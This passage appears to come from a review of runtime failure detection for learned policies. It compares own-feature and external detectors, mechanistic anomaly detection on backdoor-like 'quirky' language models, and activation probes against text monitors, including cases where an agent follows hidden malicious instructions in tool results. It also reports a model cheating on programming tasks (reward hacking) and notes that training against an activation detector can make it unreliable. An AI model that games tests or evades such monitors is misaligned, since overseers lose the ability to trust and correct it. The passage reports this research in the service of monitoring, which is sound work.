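$$(\hat u_k, \hat v_k) = \sum_p \alpha_{pk}\, c_p, \qquad \alpha_{pk} = \frac{\exp(w_k^\top z_p)}{\sum_{q}\exp(w_k^\top z_q)}.$$

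The final stage has only about 1,500 parameters, so nearly all the computation that finds the runway must go into producing the patch vectors. Valentin and colleagues approximated each patch vector as a combination of at most 8 of 512 learned directions, which they call atoms.

They sorted the atoms using the four sources of their images: a flight simulator, Google Earth Studio and two satellite map services. An atom active about equally often in all four counted as "content", and one concentrated in some of them counted as "style". The patches where selected content atoms were most active showed things like runway edges and threshold markings, while those for style atoms showed textures and rendering artefacts. The final stage placed 82% of its weight on content atoms.

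The monitor averages the patch vectors, using the weights that the network gave them, and records which atoms are active in the result. With $a_j = 1$ if atom $j$ is active and 0 otherwise, it estimates the probability that the network has what it needs:

$$\hat p = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{j} \beta_j a_j\Big), \qquad b \le 0,\; \beta_j \ge 0,$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Because of the constraints, the monitor distrusts the output by default, and an active atom can only raise its estimate. Training also penalized large values of $\beta_j$, which left about 34 atoms in use, 78% of them content atoms.

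Using those atoms, the monitor separated images containing the runway from images with all four corners out of view, at an AUROC of 0.96. This is an easy test for a landing system. A missing runway is visible in the image, so a detector with an independent encoder might do just as well, but Valentin and colleagues didn't compare the two. They also trained their monitor on examples of missing runways, which most anomaly detectors wouldn't have.

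A harder test would check whether the monitor catches large errors when the runway is in view. The network's median error was 1.9 pixels, but its mean was 4.4 because it did badly on some images, including heavily obscured ones. Valentin and colleagues note that errors above two pixels can put the estimated position off by hundreds of metres. They call their method "out-of-model-scope" detection, using the term for missing features, whereas Guérin and colleagues use it for wrong answers.

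The presence of the usual features doesn't guarantee a good answer. A second version of the network, trained without DINOv2's weights, placed a similar share of its weight (80%) on content atoms, yet its median error was 3.2 pixels. In CoinRun, a monitor of this kind would check for whatever the agent relies on, such as walls and ledges. These remain when the coin moves, so the monitor would probably not raise an alarm.

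### Was the output produced for the usual reasons?

Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed a more ambitious test in 2022. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge") uses the example of a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the security cameras will show. Normally the model predicts that the cameras will show the diamond because it predicts that the diamond will stay in the vault. If a robber replaces the diamond with a convincing fake, the model may predict the same picture for a different reason. Mechanistic anomaly detection would flag this second prediction even though the picture looks normal.

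More formally, let $f(x)$ be a number that describes the model's output, such as how strongly it predicts that the diamond will appear. On a trusted dataset, $f(x)$ varies around its mean $E[f]$. For a new input $x^*$, the detector asks how much of the deviation

$$f(x^*) - E[f]$$

comes from the same mechanisms that explain the variation on the trusted data. A very strange input can pass this test if the model handles it normally, and an ordinary one can fail it.

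ARC admitted that it had no adequate definition of an "explanation", on which the method depends. It suggested backdoors as a first practical test. A backdoor is behaviour that someone has trained into a model to appear only when the input contains a certain trigger. The trigger could be an ordinary word, so a detector that reads only the input may not flag it.

Even a perfect version of mechanistic anomaly detection might not help in CoinRun, because the agent may run past the moved coin using its usual computation. The method is better suited to a model that switches to a different way of producing its output.

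In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested simple versions of the idea on models trained to make such a switch. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on questions attributed to named characters. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained "Alice" or one of 15 similar names, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained "Bob" or one of 15 others.

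Johnston and colleagues fitted the detectors only to easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. They then tested whether the detectors could separate Bob prompts from Alice prompts, using hard questions with twelve new Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like names. They didn't test a detector that reads only the text, but such a detector would probably struggle here, because all the test names are new to it and only the model has learned which ones go with faulty answers.

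The table gives the AUROC for each task, averaged over detectors. A dash marks a model that didn't learn to treat the two kinds of name differently on that task.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | – |
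| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | – |
| Science questions | 0.52 | – |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Detection worked well for arithmetic and was unreliable for everything else. Where detection was weak on Llama, the difference in behaviour was usually weak too, but on the sentiment task the behaviour changed a lot and the detectors still did little better than chance. For the science questions, the correct answer was almost always "true" in the easy set and almost always "false" in the hard one, which may have made the ordinary Alice prompts look anomalous too.

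Johnston and colleagues also varied what the detectors read. The next table shows the results averaged over tasks, using the best scoring rule where they tried several.

| What the detector reads | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Estimated effect of each attention head on the answer | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Estimated effect of earlier layers on a probe | 0.85 | 0.74 |
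| Active units of a sparse autoencoder | – | 0.74 |
| A probe trained to recognize misconceptions | 0.64 | – |
| Change in the answer when the prompt is reworded | 0.51 | – |

The methods in the second and third rows come closest to Christiano's proposal because they estimate which parts of the network contributed to a result. They did no better overall than plain activations. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, which covers related experiments at the research group EleutherAI, also reports that no mechanistic method consistently beat baselines that use only activations.

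The detectors that read activations mostly did well or badly on the same tasks and layers. Across these, the AUROCs of two scoring rules had a correlation of 0.97. The correlation was only 0.60 between detectors that read activations and detectors that read attention-head effects, and in some cases the effects worked modestly well where activations were no better than chance. But these correlations compare performance on whole tasks, so they don't show whether two detectors flagged the same prompts.

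When the detectors could also use the unlabelled test prompts, the best average detection score rose to 0.94 for Mistral and 0.79 for Llama. That could help someone reviewing a batch of past outputs, but not someone who needs a warning the first time a model behaves differently.

### Activation probes and text monitors on the same data

Language models allow a more direct comparison, because one monitor can read the model's activations while another reads the same conversation as text. Most of these monitors are probes or classifiers trained on labelled examples, not anomaly detectors, so comparing them shows how useful each source is but not how well it helps detect unforeseen problems.

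Gao compared the two sources on several tasks. He set each threshold on separate data to keep false alarms below 5%. The table gives the share of target cases that each monitor caught, with its actual false-alarm rate in brackets.

| Target | Text monitor | Activation monitor | Combined monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes user messages | 38% (0.3%) | 50% (1.0%) | 64% (0.7%) |
| Requests the model will refuse | 61% (4.7%) | 72% (1.8%) | 72% (2.4%) |
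| Malicious instructions an agent will carry out | 5% (2.7%) | 5% (0%) | 3% (0%) |

The refusal result is the best evidence for monitoring activations. The activation monitor caught more refusals with fewer false alarms than the text monitor, even though the text monitor used forecasts from a larger language model. The advantage held when Gao removed test requests that also appeared in the training data. For high-stakes messages, the text monitor used only simple word statistics, so a stronger one might have matched the activation monitor.

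The combined monitor caught clearly more high-stakes messages than either monitor alone, which is some evidence that the two sources contain different information about those messages. It caught no more refusals than the activation monitor. Gao doesn't report how many cases only one monitor caught.

In the third setting, an agent used tools whose results contained hidden malicious instructions, and the monitors had to predict whether it would follow them. Out of 38 cases, the text and activation monitors each caught two and the combined monitor caught one. Another activation monitor, which averaged over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.92 on individual attempts but caught none of the 38 cases. With the false-alarm limit raised to 10%, the text monitor caught 58% and the main activation monitor 53%, but their actual false-alarm rates were 20% and 19%. These results don't favour text or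 activations over the other.

A fourth test, on a web agent, produced no usable alarms at all. Gao wanted 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate would stay below 5%, which requires at least $m$ safe cases with

$$0.95^m \le 0.05,$$

or 59 cases. He had 23. The activation monitor's AUROC was 0.87 and the text monitor's 0.85, but neither could get a threshold that met this standard.

Earlier comparisons mostly report overall performance. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) finds that simple probes match medium-sized language models that read the text, while using a tiny fraction of the compute. The probes' mean AUROC on unfamiliar datasets is above 0.91. In *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), probes beat much larger language models at recognizing harmful prompts, but nobody had trained those models for the task or carefully tuned their instructions.

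Such figures can't show whether the monitors catch different cases. If two monitors each catch 70 out of 100 harmful requests, together they could catch anything from 70 to 100. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an answer. It studies Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and concludes that probes on the guarded model appear to pick up signals that complement those of separate classifiers reading the text.

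### What an unusual activation shows

A detector that reads a model's activations can score how far they are from those on the training data. This distance score doesn't show what the model computed or whether the difference matters.

*Latent Undertow* (2026) describes how an ordinary typo sharply changes a language model's activations at the misspelled word, while the output stays fluent. The disturbance fades within a few tokens (the short pieces of text that the model processes). A detector that read the activations at the typo could therefore raise a false alarm, but reading them a few tokens later would largely avoid this. The paper cites an estimate that over 40% of real messages to language models contain typos or grammatical errors.

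The Alice and Bob results call for similar caution. In an earlier version of the test, every normal prompt had the name Alice and every anomalous one had the name Bob. When Johnston and colleagues added more names, detection got no better, and often much worse, on every task except modular addition. The original detectors had probably relied partly on the name itself. On modular addition, the detectors could still tell the two kinds of name apart from Mistral's activations, with an average AUROC of 0.88, even though the model's behaviour hardly changed between them.

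Probes trained on labelled examples are more specific, because each is trained to detect a particular property. But the label may not describe everything the probe responds to. *SAFE*'s failure detector, for example, could raise an alarm before the robot had made a visible mistake. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) found a clear case of this in a model working on programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating. They computed one direction in the model's activations for sentences about cheating and another for sentences in which it declined to cheat.

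The directions for cheating and for honestly giving up were partly aligned, with a cosine of 0.35, although the behaviours are opposites. Meek and colleagues suggest that both directions partly reflect the approach of a decision and the end of the model's turn. A monitor that used only the cheating direction might therefore also respond when the model honestly gives up. They reduced this problem by subtracting one direction from the other. Training a policy against a detector that reads its activations can also make that detector unreliable.

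To find out what a feature does, researchers have to change it and observe the effect. Mini and colleagues edited the maze agent's cheese channels and saw its route change. Valentin and colleagues leave such tests of their atoms to future work. Their monitor can show which of the usual atoms are missing from an image, which a distance cannot, but no one has yet shown that removing one of those atoms would make the network misplace the runway.

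## Does using both kinds of detector work better than using one?

Running both detectors should catch more failures than running one, because an own-feature detector can't react to a change that the policy's features leave out, and an external detector can't react to unusual computation inside the policy. But running both will usually cause more false alarms too. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how the system combines the alarms and how often the two detectors miss the same failures.

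### Rules for combining two alarms

Suppose detector A misses a share $m_A$ of the policy's failures, B misses a share $m_B$, and the two miss a share $m_{AB}$ in common. A flags a share $f_A$ of the policy's successes, B flags a share $f_B$, and the two flag a share $f_{AB}$ in common.

| Rule | Failures missed | Successes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm if either detector fires | $m_{AB}$ | $f_A + f_B - f_{AB}$ |
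| Alarm only if both fire | $m_A + m_B - m_{AB}$ | $f_{AB}$ |

Suppose detector A misses 50% of failures and detector B misses 80%. If their misses are independent given that the policy fails, the "either" rule, which raises an alarm when at least one detector does, misses 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%. If B catches only failures that A also catches, the rule misses 50%, the same as A alone. If the two never catch the same failure, it misses 30%, which is the best possible result. The "both" rule, which raises an alarm only when both detectors do, misses 90% under independence.

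Combining detectors also changes the alarm rate. If each detector independently flags 10% of successes, the "either" rule flags 19% and the "both" rule flags 1%. A drop in misses under the "either" rule is therefore weak evidence that B is useful. Replacing B with an alarm that goes off at random in 20% of episodes would still cut misses from 50% to 40%, while raising false alarms from 10% to 28%.

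A fair comparison fixes the false-alarm rate and resets the thresholds to meet it. It can also include a third rule, which standardizes each score by its mean and standard deviation on normal data and adds the two:

$$s = \frac{s_A-\mu_A}{\sigma_A} + \frac{s_B-\mu_B}{\sigma_B}.$$

The table below shows the share of failures that each rule catches when it flags exactly 10% of successes. The calculation assumes that both detectors' scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and independent given the outcome, and that both detectors have the same false-alarm rate. In the first column, every failure raises both scores by 1.28 on average. In the second, every failure raises A's score by 1.28 and B's by 0.44. In the third, half the failures raise only A's score, by 3, and the other half raise only B's, by the same amount.

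| Rule | Equally good detectors | One good, one weak | Each good at different failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better detector alone | 50% | 50% | 53% |
| Either fires | 59% | 44% | 92% |
| Both fire | 62% | 38% | 31% |
| Sum of scores | 70% | 47% | 80% |

Adding a weak detector can make the system worse, because it uses up part of the alarm budget. Weighting each score in the sum by how informative it is would raise the 47% to 53%, but choosing the weights requires examples of failure. The sum works best when both detectors respond to the same failures; if they respond to different ones, the "either" rule is best.

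It is also optimistic to assume that two scores are independent if they come from one network or from networks with similar training. Li and colleagues, for instance, gained little by adding two scores from a single classifier. Römer and colleagues' FIPER raises an alarm only when both of its scores cross their thresholds, which caused fewer false alarms than using either score alone.

### Sentinel

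*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduced Sentinel, which combines an own-feature detector with an external one. The first is STAC, which checks whether a robot policy's successive plans agree. The second is a vision-language model, which uses the camera video so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit to judge whether the robot is failing. Sentinel raises an alarm if either detector does.

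STAC should quickly catch erratic failures, in which the robot keeps changing its plan, while the vision-language model should catch failures in which the robot moves smoothly but makes no progress, such as putting a cloth down in the wrong place. The second kind is closer to the CoinRun agent's mistake, because the policy's behaviour gives no sign of trouble.

In the simulated tests, two robot arms closed a box or covered an object with a cloth. In the real test, a robot pushed a chair under a table. To provoke failures, the researchers changed the size of the box and the starting positions of the object and the chair. Each cell gives the share of failures caught, then the share of successes flagged.

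| Test | STAC | Vision-language model | Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box, erratic failures | 99%, 6% | 77%, 9% | 100%, 13% |
| Closing a box, no progress | 65%, 3% | 88%, 11% | 96%, 14% |
| Covering an object, no progress | 12%, 7% | 79%, 16% | 82%, 20% |
| Pushing a real chair | 80%, 10% | 90%, 0% | 100%, 10% |

Sentinel caught the most failures in every test, but only in the second row was it clearly more accurate overall than the better of its two detectors (92% against 89%). On erratic failures, it was less accurate than STAC alone (91% against 96%). In the chair test, Sentinel and the vision-language model each classified 19 of 20 episodes correctly.

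The second row is the best evidence for combining the two. Sentinel caught 8 percentage points more failures than the vision-language model alone, and wrongly flagged 3 points more successes. Random extra alarms at that rate would have caught less than half a point more failures. STAC missed 35% of failures and the vision-language model missed 12%. If their misses were independent among failures, about 4% of failures would be missed by both, which is what Agia and colleagues found. The object-covering test also fits independence, because both detectors together missed 18% of failures and the expected figure was 18.5%. STAC added little there because it caught so few of the failures.

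A new user should expect worse results than these, because the vision-language model was matched to the task. The figures come from GPT-4o for the box and the chair and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the cloth, and neither model worked well on both simulated tasks. GPT-4o wrongly flagged about 95% of the successes with the cloth, and Claude wrongly flagged 65% of those with the box. Sentinel did better with the cloth when Claude was asked three differently worded questions and the majority answer was used, catching 88% of failures and flagging 11% of successes. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may work well with less adjustment.

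In his dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), Agia defends the "either" rule by arguing that nobody can tune weights for failures they haven't seen, and that the best weights for known failures may work poorly on new ones. The rule also lets a fast detector stop the robot without waiting for a slow one. He acknowledges that false alarms can add up, and leaves more sophisticated rules to future work.

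### CLIP and the policy's encoder on the same episodes

The vision-language model has an advantage over an anomaly detector because it is given a description of what the robot is supposed to do. Sentinel's results therefore don't show that adding a novelty score from a frozen encoder would help. The box-closing test allows a more direct comparison because Agia and colleagues also computed Mahalanobis distances using the policy's own features, CLIP features and features from a pretrained ResNet. They summed each score over the episode and set all the thresholds the same way.

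| What the detector reads | Ordinary boxes: failures caught, successes flagged | Resized boxes: failures caught, successes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's encoder | 25%, 2% | 100%, 100% |
| CLIP | 100%, 5% | 100%, 100% |
| ResNet | 100%, 5% | 100%, 100% |
| STAC (policy's plans) | 100%, 6% | 99%, 7% |

All three novelty detectors flagged every episode with a resized box, although the policy still closed 41% of those boxes. Combining these detectors can't remove the false alarms, because when two detectors both flag every episode, the "either" and "both" rules do too. STAC flagged only 7% of the successful episodes because it responds to the policy's plans, which stayed consistent when the policy could handle the new box.

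On ordinary boxes, the external encoders seem far better than the policy's own. This is some of the most direct evidence on the choice of encoder, but it has limitations. The policy succeeded in 91% of these episodes, so there were few failures to catch. Its encoder read three-dimensional point clouds, while CLIP and ResNet read camera images, so the input changed along with the encoder. The summed scores also grow with the length of an episode, so CLIP's alarms, which came after almost 16 seconds on average out of a possible 24, may partly have reflected how long the robot was taking.

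In another simulated task, pushing a T-shaped block into place, a novelty score based on feature distance did fairly well because unfamiliar scenes happened to coincide with failures. STAC was still the only method with a balanced accuracy above 90%.

### Three monitors for finding a runway

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, combined monitors for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They tested the network on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were absent from its training data. On 20.2% of the images, the network made an error, meaning that it missed the runway, placed it too inaccurately or reported one that wasn't there.

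The first two monitors are external detectors. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude, as other sensors would measure them, are within the ranges for a normal approach. The second rejects an image if its brightness, saturation, entropy or amount of edges is extreme compared with the training images. The third monitor is an own-feature detector, which rejects the network's logits if they fall outside boxes drawn around the logits of correct detections.

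The study's "residual hazard" is the share of all images on which the network errs and no monitor rejects the image. This is the joint miss rate, measured over all images rather than just failures. Its "availability cost" is the share of all images that the monitors reject although the network is right. The last column below shows the residual hazard expected if the system rejected the same number of images at random, calculated from the published figures.

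| Monitors | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Residual hazard, random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.202 | 0 | 0.202 |
| Position | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.161 |
| Image statistics | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.163 |
| Logits | 0.162 | 0.066 | 0.181 |
| Position and image statistics | 0.127 | 0.275 | 0.132 |
| Position and logits | 0.127 | 0.203 | 0.146 |
| Image statistics and logits | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.147 |
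| All three | 0.105 | 0.311 | 0.120 |

The external monitors did little better than random rejection. The network was wrong on about 22% of the images that the position monitor rejected, against 20% overall, so it performed almost as well outside the approved approach as inside it. It was wrong on 38% of the images that the logits monitor rejected. A position monitor may still be useful, because an aircraft outside its approved approach is a problem even if the network finds the runway.

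Combining the logits monitor with one external monitor worked better than combining the two external monitors. Position with logits and position with image statistics both had a residual hazard of 0.127, but the availability cost was 0.203 with logits and 0.275 with image statistics. Adding the logits monitor to both external ones lowered the residual hazard from 0.127 to 0.105 and raised the availability cost by only 0.036. Nearly two in five of the additional images rejected were errors, about twice the share expected from random rejection.

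Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another, because the number of errors a combination catches is close to the sum of what its monitors catch separately. But monitors that raised alarms independently and at random would show almost the same pattern if each caught only a fifth of the errors. The position and logits monitors together caught slightly fewer errors than they would have if their alarms were independent. The combinations with the logits monitor beat random rejection mainly because that monitor is good on its own. The researchers also didn't test the logits monitor with a larger alarm budget, which would have shown whether the other monitors are needed.

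The results were different for images that the researchers had blurred, brightened or covered with fog or noise. On most of these sets, the image-statistics monitor left a much lower residual hazard, largely because it rejected nearly every image. With medium fog, the network was still right on 74% of images, but the monitor rejected most of those too. Adding the logits monitor there lowered the residual hazard only from 0.062 to 0.050. Adding it seemed to help more with medium frosted blur, where the hazard fell from 0.327 to 0.275, but only 39% of the additional rejected images were errors, no higher a share than random rejection would have found.

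Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images. The image-statistics monitor rejected every image, while the logits monitor rejected 13%, and the network was wrong on only about a third of those. This is probably because the logits monitor checks the features of each runway the network detects, so it has nothing to check when noise prevents the network from detecting any. An external detector is useful in this case, even one that uses just four image statistics.

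Dario and colleagues consider the loss of availability too great for safety-critical use. Even with all three monitors, the system would needlessly reject 31% of images and still miss about half of the network's errors. Ferreira and colleagues describe a similar problem with emergency brakes. A simple laser sensor can't tell a pedestrian from a moving vehicle, so a car that relies on it has to stop for everything.

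### The cost of running and maintaining detectors

Delay can cancel the benefit of an external detector. GPT-4o took 14.0 seconds on average to answer a question about the robot's video, but the cloth-covering task lasted only about 13 seconds. Agia and colleagues ran their detectors on recorded episodes, so the detection times they report probably leave out this delay. They consider the delay acceptable because a robot that is only failing to make progress rarely needs to be stopped immediately. They queried the model only twice per episode, which also limits the expense.

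STAC reacts faster but has to sample 32 or 256 plans, depending on the task, each time the policy plans. The researchers call the added time negligible because a graphics processor can compute the plans in parallel. It may not be negligible for larger policies such as π0. In the *SAFE* study, sampling just ten actions at each step slowed π0 considerably.

The two kinds of detector also need access to different data. A logits monitor needs the network's internal values, which a supplier may not provide. STAC needs only repeated samples of the policy's plans. Detectors that use CLIP or image statistics need only the camera images, and can reject an image before the network they guard has processed it. The position monitor needs other sensors, but its rules are explicit, so they are easier to verify and certify.

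The vision-language model can work from a task description alone, and the position monitor needs only its fixed ranges, but the other detectors need reference data. For STAC and the novelty scores, the researchers collected 50 successful episodes for each simulated task and 10 for the real-world task. They manually removed successful episodes that included unacceptable behaviour. For example, a robot may close the box but damage its lids, and including that episode would teach the detector that such behaviour is normal.

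Ten episodes are too few for a strict limit on false alarms. STAC's score is a running total of changes between plans, and because no change can be negative, the total never falls. An episode therefore triggers an alarm at some point exactly when its final total exceeds the threshold. If the threshold is the largest final total among $M$ successful episodes, a standard result gives

$$P(\text{false alarm}) \le \frac{1}{M+1}$$

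for a new success under the same conditions. Ten episodes can guarantee a rate of about 9%, and a guarantee of 5% takes at least 19. The guarantee doesn't cover successes in changed conditions or the vision-language model's alarms.

Updating the policy adds more work. The new version computes different features, so an own-feature detector needs new reference vectors as well as a new threshold. CLIP's vectors for old images stay valid, but a CLIP detector may still need a new threshold. When Agia set STAC's thresholds from the demonstrations used to train the policy, false alarms rose significantly. He attributes this to the policy getting into situations that the demonstrations don't cover. The study didn't test detectors across policy updates, but this result suggests that an external detector could flag an updated policy's normal behaviour if the policy gets into situations that its predecessor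 avoided.

### When to use which

An own-feature detector is the better choice when the policy often handles unfamiliar inputs well. With resized boxes, STAC caught almost as many failures as the novelty scores and raised far fewer false alarms. On ordinary runway images, the logits monitor also caught more failures per alarm than either external monitor. The choice of signal matters too, because a novelty score computed from the policy's own features flagged every resized box.

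An external detector is more useful when the policy fails confidently but the mistake is visible, as with the misplaced cloth, or when a damaged image leaves little in the policy's features for a detector to check. For the first kind of failure, the detector probably has to be given the goal. A vision-language model told that the agent should collect the coin might detect the agent running past it, while a novelty score from CLIP would still have to distinguish a moved coin from a new background.

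Raising an alarm when either detector does makes sense if tests show that each catches failures the other misses, and if the supervisor can handle the extra alarms. The box-closing failures without progress meet the first condition. If interruptions are a serious problem and both detectors already catch most failures, as in FIPER, it is better to require both alarms. If one detector is much weaker, it is usually better to give the stronger one the whole alarm budget.
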